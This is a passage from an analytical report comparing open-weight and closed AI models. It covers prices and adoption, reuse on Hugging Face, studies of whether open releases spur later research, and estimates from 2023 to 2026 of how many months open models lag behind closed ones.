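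After allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute a threefold fall per year to better algorithms. They count distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs as better algorithms, so serving software can explain only part of the fall.

Open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models had the highest scores. A fixed level of ability became much cheaper, but the cost of running the best models available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because they were larger and wrote more reasoning before answering.

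Open models' prices can also go up. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla recorded as the first increase in an open model's list price.

### Why don't more people use the cheaper models?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many open and closed models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet they processed 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue. Some customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks.

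The researchers estimate that switching in such cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, or about 70% of estimated spending. The figure is rough because OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market. The researchers also compared only prices and test scores. A company may stay with a closed model because it trusts the supplier, wants to avoid a Chinese model, or would have to retest its product after switching. If so, customers spent much of the $24.8 billion on these other benefits, and only some of it was wasted.

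Use of open models has since grown. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, had open weights, according to Mozilla. OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to switch between models, so its customers may have adopted open ones faster than others did. Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for roughly a third of all use in July, but only 4% of revenue.

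### From trying a model to running a product

A survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData suggests another reason. In May 2026 they questioned 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who used open models ran them in production (in a working product), compared with 63% of those who used closed models.

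This 12-point gap is smaller when measured across everyone surveyed, of whom about 40% ran an open model in production and 45% ran a closed one. Open models are free to download, so developers may try more of them without intending to use them in a product.

The production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that missing tools and support hold open models back, since large companies have the money and expertise to overcome most other obstacles. That is plausible, but security rules could also explain the gap. Large companies tend to have strict ones, and closed suppliers often include the necessary certifications in their standard service.

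The most common complaint about open models was the cost of hardware and computing, which 27% of respondents named. Next came security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), difficult deployment (23%) and a lack of specialised support (22%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Kimi K3 illustrates these costs. vLLM needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs to run it, or 16 of the older B200s, and most companies with many users will need more. At launch, the software depended on unfinished versions of other programs. K3 also sometimes requested tools in a format that its own software could not read, so vLLM's developers advised companies to check these requests and retry the ones that failed. Companies can avoid much of this work by paying a host to run the model. The host buys the hardware, maintains the software and includes those costs in its price.

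## Do open releases cause more research and better later models?

For Kimi K3's attention code and the FineWeb datasets, developers recorded what they reused. These cases show that reuse can help later work, but not how often it does, because there is little to write about when nobody builds on a release. For a broader picture, researchers have counted reuse across all of Hugging Face, and a few have tried to measure how much later work the releases caused.

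### Family trees of models

Developers who upload a model to Hugging Face can record which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. A model's children are the models that developers made directly from it by training, compressing or merging it.

IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family tree, with 146 descendants. The base model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantised copies and five are fine-tuned models. The other 128 descendants all come from two of the fine-tuned models, and the tree reaches five generations.

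Across the whole collection, Laufer and colleagues counted chains made up only of fine-tuning. Each model has one parent in these counts, so they also show how many fine-tuned models have an ancestor at a given distance.

| Fine-tuned models with a recorded... | Number | Share of all 1.86 million models |
|---|---|---|
| parent | 191,072 | 10.3% |
| grandparent | 40,922 | 2.2% |
| great-grandparent | 10,965 | 0.6% |

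About a fifth of the fine-tuned models with a recorded parent started from a model that someone had already fine-tuned. A few family trees of models are nearly 40 generations deep. Many others are what Laufer and colleagues call broadcasts, in which one base model has a great many direct descendants but few later ones.

The trees omit some of the most important reuse. Developers often leave the parent's name blank, and Hugging Face has no record of who copied a published design. Kimi K2 borrowed much of its architecture from DeepSeek's V3, but Moonshot trained its own weights, so the two models belong to different trees. Vicuna reused Alpaca's training recipe but started from LLaMA's weights, so a tree would show Vicuna and Alpaca only as siblings.

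The trees also include a lot of minor work. Models derived from the same base model resemble each other more than they resemble the base model, which suggests that developers tend to make similar changes to it. The comparison uses developers' descriptions of their models, such as the task, language and licence, so it doesn't show that the models perform alike. But it gives a reason to doubt that every derivative is a different contribution.

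Later generations also come with less documentation. On average, a parent model's description page is about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30% of derivative models have pages that mention automatic generation. A developer who wants to build on a grandchild model can download its weights but may learn little about how it was made.

### A few base models account for most reuse

Downloads give some idea of which models people use. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted no more than one download of a model per user per day, and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. To trace where models came from, they checked 2,875 of the most popular ones by hand, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

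Within this popular group, 7% of downloads went to models at least two adaptations away from their base. The shares for individual second-round methods add up to 16%, perhaps because one model can use several methods. The figure for Hugging Face as a whole may be higher, since less popular models probably include more derivatives. Still, most downloads seem to be of base models or models adapted directly from them.

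Many of these downloads have little to do with large language models. In 2025 the median downloaded model had only 406 million parameters, and the data include models that classify images or transcribe speech. Among models created in the latest year, more than 22% of downloads went to groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for example by quantising them for laptops, and a developer training a new base model has little use for such copies.

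Reuse is also concentrated in a few models. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.3%, accounted for 80% of fine-tuned models. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80%. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration fell for several years after 2021 as hobbyists and online communities published more models. It started to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen became very popular.

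Bhandari and colleagues also studied how the use of a single base model changes over time. They borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations. The number of fine-tuned models *t* months after release is

$$c(t) = e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1$$

Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. μ determines how soon it rises, and σ determines how long the rise takes. The total levels off at *e*^λ − 1, so a base model with λ = 5 would end up with about 147 fine-tuned versions, and one with λ = 7 would end up with about 1,100.

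The formula fits most models reasonably well but describes sudden jumps badly. It predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. That is more than half the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years, so the forecast was almost certainly far too high, even allowing for different ways of counting. The general pattern is more believable. Interest in a base model surges and then fades, and developers move on to a newer one.

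### Why many derivatives are weak evidence of compounding

The family trees show that developers reuse public releases in later public releases on a very large scale, which meets the first test for compounding. But most of the reuse runs from a base model to its derivatives. For releases to compound through these trees, the developer of the next base model would need to use a derivative's data, its training method or what it revealed about the old model's faults.

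If the developer takes one good dataset from one of a thousand derivatives and ignores the rest, that derivative has contributed more to later models than the other 999. The family trees and download counts would look the same if the developer had ignored all thousand derivatives.

The concentration of reuse is also hard to interpret. Later work may depend heavily on 52 base models, or people may choose popular models only because they have tutorials and software support, and would manage nearly as well with others.

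The best examples of open work contributing to later base models come from kinds of reuse other than fine-tuning. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's attention design, and Nvidia built on two groups' open datasets. Such cases are much rarer than fine-tuned models, but each can affect a model that later gets thousands of derivatives.

### Research that needs access to the weights

Some research cannot be done through a closed model's programming interface. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights. It compared them with more than 130 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight types.

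Five types of research are possible only with the weights, including continued pretraining, compressing a model, combining models and measuring how well a chip runs one. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internal calculations to understand how it works usually need the weights too. Some closed developers offer limited versions of these, but they were rarely enough for researchers. The remaining type, prompting, works with any model, and it made up almost all the research in the papers on closed models.

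Nearly 90% of the papers that needed weights had authors at academic institutions, about half had authors at companies, and about 35% had both. Universities usually can't afford to train large models, so this fits the idea that open weights bring more people into the field. It could also just reflect that academics publish more.

The review is good evidence that open weights make certain kinds of research possible. It can't show how much extra research they cause, because CSET selected the papers for their use of weights. Without any open models, some of these researchers would have trained small models themselves or studied something else. If only one open model had been missing, most could have used another. So a field such as compression research may need open weights without needing any particular release.

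*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers far more papers: 48,129, each of which used a single family of models. Its statistical analysis relates the choice of an open-weight family to the publication date, the subject and any links to China. This kind of analysis can show which researchers choose open models, but finding out whether the models led to more research would require comparing what happened with and without them.

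### Did LLaMA's release increase research?

Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 is the closest thing AI has to a test case. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) compared how many contributions two groups of people made on GitHub, the website where most programmers share code, before and after the release. One group was about 6,400 language-model researchers, who could use LLaMA in their work. The other was about 4,800 contributors to 20 software projects unrelated to AI.

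The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first without LLaMA. Suppose, for example, that the language-model researchers went from 10 contributions a month to 18, while the other programmers went from 10 to 12. The second group's growth suggests that the researchers would have reached 12 anyway. They reached 18, so the estimated effect of the release is a 50% increase. Habibi's actual estimates range from 40% to 140%.

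This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without LLaMA, which is hard to believe for early 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT twelve weeks before LLaMA's release, and less than a week after the release it began selling programmers cheap access to the model behind ChatGPT. Both gave language-model researchers new reasons to write code, and probably mattered much less to people working on other software. Habibi checked whether GPT-4's launch or the timing of conference deadlines could explain the result, but did not check ChatGPT. The two groups had also started to diverge before LLaMA came out, which suggests something else was already affecting one of them.

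The choice of researchers may have inflated the estimate too. Habibi identified them from papers published up to January 2024, eleven months after the release, and does not mention excluding people who entered the field in between. For example, a programmer might have done little on GitHub in 2022, become interested in language models because of ChatGPT and published a paper in late 2023. They would be in the first group and show a large increase in activity even if they had never used LLaMA.

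LLaMA surely caused some of the increase. Alpaca and Vicuna were built from its weights, and llama.cpp began in March 2023 as a program for running LLaMA on a laptop. But even Habibi's lowest estimate, 40%, could include a large effect from ChatGPT. The study also measures how active people were, and that activity may have led to better models or only to derivatives that nobody uses.

Meta's original release plan might have allowed a better comparison, between the first approved researchers and similar ones who were still waiting, but the leak soon made this impossible.

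### Do a model's users help to improve its successor?

Companies that release models often hope to learn from the people who use them. Users may find faults, publish useful training data or discover better ways to fine-tune the model. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure whether this makes the company's next model better. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Their central equation is

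$$q_{\text{next}} = \rho\,q + \theta_s E + \theta_p \ln S + \omega$$

Here *q* is the current model's quality, taken from a benchmark index and put on a scale from 0 to 1. *E* is the number of downstream developers who have built on the model, which Jamison and Yu measure by counting the models derived from it on Hugging Face. *S* is the size of the next model in parameters, and ω covers everything else. They also allow each company to have its own average level of quality.

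Based on the 62 models that could be matched with their successors, the estimated effect of each downstream developer on the successor's score, θₛ, is 0.0005. A model with 100 more downstream developers would have a successor that scores about 0.05 higher. That is a substantial gain when the average score is about 0.25, but the average model had only 24 downstream developers, who would add about 0.012. Doubling the size of the next model adds about 0.023, as much as 46 more downstream developers.

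The estimate is statistically weak because it is significant only at the 10% level and comes from five companies. It also may not reflect anything the companies learned from users. Benchmark scores and the use of Hugging Face both grew during this period, and two things that both grow will appear related even if neither affects the other. Jamison and Yu allowed for changes over time when they studied adoption, but not in their equation for quality. A model's popularity might also lead its owner to spend more on the next one, which would improve quality without any help from users.

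Jamison and Yu describe a cycle in which openness attracts developers, their work improves the next model, and the better model attracts more developers. Their own estimates cast doubt on the last step. In their adoption equation, the effect of quality on how many developers build on a model is

$$11.1 - 14.9 \times \text{openness}$$

Openness is a score between 0 and 1 based on each model's published weights, licence, data and other features. Above about 0.74, the effect of quality on new derivatives becomes negative. The median score is 0.87, so for a typical open model, better quality goes with *fewer* new derivatives. This may be because better models tend to be larger and harder to fine-tune, and people could still be using them in other ways. But if the cycle depends on derivatives, as assumed in the equation for quality, it appears to break down above 0.74.

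Jamison and Yu also estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the company, and they infer that companies must expect long-term gains. They did not observe these costs or benefits. They assumed an immediate benefit of 2.5 per adopter and worked out which costs would make the companies' actual choices profitable. When they held those costs fixed and estimated the immediate benefit again, they got 0.03. Repeating the two steps did not bring the values into agreement, because the calculation was unstable. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting value of 2.5 and on the assumption that companies chose the most profitable level of openness.

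These results are compatible with Lambert's view that users of open models send back very little. Companies may learn something from their users, but the estimates don't show that they learn enough to start a self-reinforcing cycle. The study includes no closed models, so it can't show whether companies that release their weights improve their models faster than those that don't.

### Evidence from genes and mice

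Economists have clearer evidence from biology, where access to some research materials changed while access to similar ones stayed the same. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. It restricted commercial use of its data and charged companies for access. The restrictions on each gene lasted up to two years, until the public project resequenced it and made the data free.

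Williams compared these genes with ones that had been free from the start, and also followed the same genes as their restrictions ended. She estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The restrictions were short, but their effect persisted after the genes became free. The form of the restriction seems to matter, though, because Sampat and Williams found in 2019 that ordinary patents on genes had little average effect on later research.

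*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied how easier access to genetically engineered mice affected research. The chemical company DuPont controlled two important types and imposed strict conditions on scientists who wanted to use them. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to make access much easier for academics. Research building on DuPont's types increased compared with research on mice that the agreements did not affect. Much of the growth came from scientists new to the area, who explored a wider range of topics.

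These studies have a big advantage over Habibi's. A general boom in genetics would have affected both free and restricted genes, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. ChatGPT, by contrast, affected language-model researchers far more than the programmers Habibi compared them with.

The finding about newcomers probably applies to AI. Open weights reduce the cost of getting started, much as DuPont's agreements did, and CSET's review suggests that they also allow a wider range of research. The size of the effect will probably differ, because a developer can often replace Llama with Qwen, whereas a scientist studying a particular gene can't substitute another. Restricting one model should therefore reduce research less than restricting one gene, but restricting all open models at once could reduce the kinds of research that need weights by much more than 20% to 30%.

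Neither study shows compounding in the sense of *p* greater than zero. Both measured how much research people did with a gene or a mouse, not whether that research made the next discovery easier. Murray and colleagues came closest by checking whether scientists kept creating new engineered mice. Easier access did not reduce the number of new mice, which eases the worry that openness discourages invention but does not show that openness sped it up. The result also may not apply to companies that train models, because they have to recover their costs, while academic scientists have public funding and careers that reward publication.

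The second test is whether reuse led to more or better work than would have happened anyway. Reuse probably did increase the amount of research, given the biology studies and the kinds of work that are impossible without weights, though nobody has a reliable figure for AI. On the quality of later models, controlled experiments within single projects, such as Nvidia's comparison of web datasets and Z.ai's comparison of attention designs, are more convincing than any of the studies of whole populations.

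A licence could provide the kind of comparison that Williams had. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for instance, withholds rights from companies based in the European Union, so a researcher could check whether European companies built less on it than similar companies elsewhere. But the European companies could easily have switched to Qwen or DeepSeek, so the comparison would mostly measure how much one release matters when others are available.

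## How far have open models been behind closed ones, from 2023 to 2026?

If released work helps followers, open-weight models should reach the leaders' scores sooner than they otherwise would. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the releases, but several groups have measured how far behind open models were. Most report the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. Some also report the score gap, the difference in score between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same date.

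### How Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index, a score compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, to calculate how far the model lagged behind closed ones. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from exam design. The method estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can place models that took different tests on one scale.

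K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. None had by 3 December, so the lag was then 93 days.

The result also depends on when a model counts as open. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, when it was only 52 days behind. Raschka counts from the release of the weights, because until then nobody else could run the model.

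A lag measured on release day is shorter than the typical lag. Kimi K3, the previous model, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag rose from 95 to 195 days, averaging about 145, before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64.

The score gap, by contrast, can jump in a day when a closed developer releases a better model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it, 3 points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by then, though changes to the index could also explain part of the increase.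 On the Progress Index, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on 3 December, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro.

### What a constant lag means

Suppose *C*(*t*) is the best closed score at time *t*, and open models are always *L* months behind. The best open score is then

$$O(t) = C(t - L)$$

Open models repeat closed models' progress *L* months later, so a constant lag means both advance at the same speed. If the lag shrinks, open models are improving faster than closed models did at the same scores.

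The score gap is roughly the lag in months multiplied by the number of points closed models gain each month. If closed models gain 10 points a month, a three-month lag produces a gap of 30 points. If they speed up to 20 points a month and open models stay three months behind, the gap grows to 60. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether open models are keeping up, depending on whether they look at the score gap or the lag.

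Neither measure shows who benefits from open releases. If these releases sped up leaders and followers equally, the lag could stay the same while both advanced faster.

### Meta's models and a slow frontier, 2023 to mid-2024

Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, were the basis for Alpaca and Vicuna but were far from the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, in July.

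In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research company SemiAnalysis tested Llama 2 on four benchmarks popular at the time, covering school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and academic knowledge. They scaled the scores so that the best of the period on each benchmark was 100, then averaged across the four. Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was cheaper and weaker than GPT-4.

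Open models then gained ground partly because the best closed models barely improved. OpenAI spent much of the next year making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and its scores rose only a little. Meanwhile, the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took nearly twice as much computing as training the original GPT-4.

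Estimates of how far behind this model was range from about one month to 16:

- **About 16 months.** In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch's finding that Llama 3.1 405B took this long to match the first version of GPT-4.
- **71 days.** On the Progress Index, it reached a score that a closed model had first reached 71 days earlier. That was the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.
- **About one month.** The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before.

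When frontier scores are nearly flat, a small difference in score can change the measured lag a lot. In the October 2025 version of the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1, GPT-4o 128.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0. These differences are small enough to be noise. Depending on which differences an analyst ignores, the closed model that Llama matched could be one month old or much older.

### DeepSeek and the first reasoning models, late 2024 to 2025

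OpenAI ended this period of near-equality on 12 September 2024 by releasing o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's tests, the full version, o1, outscored Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model tested at the time, by 20 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and by 29 on hard competition mathematics.

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December. Cloutier and colleagues gave it 94.1 on their tests for the earlier period, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. By that measure, DeepSeek took about seven and a half months to nearly match GPT-4o. Epoch's figures suggest that DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the computing that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But V3 was not a reasoning model, so it could not compete with o1 on the newer tests.

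DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, only 25 days after V3. Raschka puts it level with o1-preview and 130 days behind the closed frontier. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests for reasoning models, R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1, a gap that an updated version closed in May 2025. Open models therefore started much closer to the closed leaders in the reasoning period than they had earlier, when Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo.

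V3 had also put DeepSeek ahead of Meta among open developers. On the October 2025 version of the ECI, V3 scored 132.3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but it scored 133.5, below the 136.2 of an updated V3 released 12 days earlier. Since then, Chinese companies have released most of the leading open models.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed in July 2025 but scored 134.8 on the ECI, below the 139.6 of DeepSeek's May reasoning model. K2 did not reason at length before answering, but Moonshot released a version that did, K2 Thinking, in November. In Epoch's recalculated May 2026 index, K2 Thinking scores 145.6 and the September version of the ordinary K2 scores 141.2.

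OpenAI also released open weights that summer, but did not take the lead among open models. Its gpt-oss-120b, published on 5 August 2025, scored 140.8 on the May 2026 index. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored 145.8, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss-120b, scored 150.0. A leading laboratory can release open weights without releasing those of its best model, so such a release does not necessarily narrow the gap.

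### From GLM-5.2 to Amazon Ergo, 2026

By late 2025, developers were competing mainly on agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks such as fixing software. Open models took several months to catch up with the first strong closed agents. On Cloutier and colleagues' newer tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in June.

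An open model can match a closed model that is only a few months old and still score well below a newer one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared 324 open models with earlier closed ones on the Intelligence Index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

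Kimi K3 came out the next month. Raschka's 95-day lag puts it level with GPT-5.5. It did even better on AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work from large collections of files. Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1,543, behind only Fable 5 at 1,574 and far above K2.6 at 816. But K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

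K3.1 Pro was a smaller project than its score might suggest, because Moonshot AI did not have to pretrain a new base model. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%.

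Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. It scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind closed models, while K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was 93 days behind, a difference of about three months.

An open model can be level with the frontier on one kind of work and far behind on another, which these overall figures do not show. Amazon (2026) published results for many models, some from its own runs and some from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, compared with 75.2% for Fable 5.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing, K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%, compared with 70.2% for Fable 5.2.

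### Is the lag still shrinking?

Epoch's researchers estimated that open models lagged behind closed ones by about a year in November 2024, about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These figures do not form a simple trend, although they appear to show a rapid fall followed by a small rise.

The three-month figure is an average from January 2023 to October 2025 (more exactly, 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). It includes the period in which Epoch had earlier found a lag of about a year, so most of the apparent fall must come from the change of method. For the later estimate, Epoch used the ECI and treated an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. DeepSeek V2, for instance, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counts as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months.

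Epoch's May 2026 estimate covers only 1 January to 28 May of that year. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test this, they resampled the benchmark data many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. On average, the lag was four months and the score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

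If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months. That two-month difference is larger than the change since the previous estimate, which was about half a month. By late November 2026 Epoch had not updated its general estimate, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that open models are catching up faster. They think using one set of tests for all years is misleading, because popular tests eventually stop being useful for distinguishing models. So they split the years into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose suitable tests for each. To keep the comparison fair, they ran each open model with software and settings from the time of its release. They measured how long open models took to pass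 the closed model that began each period.

GPT-3.5 Turbo went on sale in March 2023, and the open model Llama 3.1 405B passed it about 17 months later. Open models took 8.5 months to pass o1 and 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each period.

This pattern consists of only two halvings across three periods that they chose after the fact, and both halvings depend on the choice of starting model. In their own tests, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5, and open models took six months to pass it. If the agent period started with GPT-5.2, the time would fall by less than a third instead of by half. In the early period, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in seven and a half months. If GPT-4o had been the starting model, the time would have risen slightly between the first two periods.

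Closed developers also began releasing models more often. On average, a new closed model came out every 213 days in the early period, every 120 days in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the agent period. Open models therefore took about 2.4 closed releases to catch up in the early period, 2.2 in the reasoning period and 2.9 in the agent period, so the lag halved only when measured in months. This doesn't prove that open models are falling behind, because each new release may now be a smaller step.

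Raschka's figures avoid the problem of choosing periods, because they place every model on the same index. They show no clear trend between 2024 and 2026. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, R1 was 130, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. This list excludes Ergo, which was 175 days behind, because a better open model was already available. The analysis starts in May 2024, so it misses the period when open models were furthest behind.

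The table puts the main estimates in order of date.

| Date or period | Source | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to July 2024 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 17 |
| July 2024 | Raschka | Progress Index, Llama 3.1 405B at release | 2.3 |
| November 2024 | TIME, on Epoch's report | Best open models against earlier closed ones | about 12 |
| December 2024 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V3 at release | 9.8 |
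| January 2025 | Raschka | Progress Index, DeepSeek-R1 at release | 4.3 |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass o1 | 8.5 |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI average, near-ties count as matches | 3.5 |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass Opus 4.5 | 4.8 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI average, near-ties count as matches | 4 |
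| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI average, open score must be higher | 6 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 at release | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3 at release | 3.1 |
| November 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2.1 |
| 1 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo at release | 5.8 |
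| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 |

Open models came much closer to the frontier between 2023 and early 2025, according to the sources that cover 2023. In July 2023, Llama 2 was far below GPT-3.5 Turbo, while in January 2025 R1 matched a closed model that was about four months old. The gap shrank similarly in Epoch's May 2026 index, from about 13 points between GPT-4 and Llama 2 in July 2023 to about 4 points between GPT-5 and Qwen3 in August 2025.

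The sources disagree about what has happened since. On Epoch's index, the score gap grew again, to about 8 points in early 2026, though each model's score is uncertain by several points. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. It found longer lags on private tests than on public ones. When GLM-5 came out in February 2026, Lambert argued in Interconnects that the lag was holding steady at about six months. Cloutier and colleagues see it shrinking, as does yaroslavvb, whose shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

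Part of the disagreement comes from the starting date. The gap was 9.8 months when V3 was released in December 2024 and about four months when R1 followed 25 days later, so analysts who start with V3 find a large fall, while those who start with R1 find little change. R1 is probably the better starting point, because V3 was an older type of model and the tests favoured reasoning.

On that view, the lag has stayed at roughly three to six months since early 2025, and changes within that range are too small to distinguish from differences in method. Open developers had to work much faster to keep the lag steady, because the leading closed laboratories released new models more than twice as often in the agent period as in the reasoning period.

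## Why do estimates of the gap disagree?

Estimates differ even for a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. yaroslavvb found it level with GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), rated it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking, and found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long ones.

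| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

The model and the date are the same in every row, so the choice of test alone can double the lag.

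### Public and private tests

The analysis of 17 benchmarks that found the smallest lag around R1's release also compared public tests with private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret. In 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

The researchers suspect that open developers filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or train more on similar tasks. They also speculate that the lag is longer in real work, because the large closed laboratories have more varied data and more business customers. The research institute Epoch AI found some support for this in a small trial. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. But private tests don't always favour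 closed models. The open model Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work.

Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the public and private tests cover different kinds of work. The public tests include school mathematics, academic knowledge and programming, while the private ones include research mathematics, abstract puzzles and long tasks for agents. Nobody ran the same test in both public and private versions, so some of the extra four months may come from the type of task.

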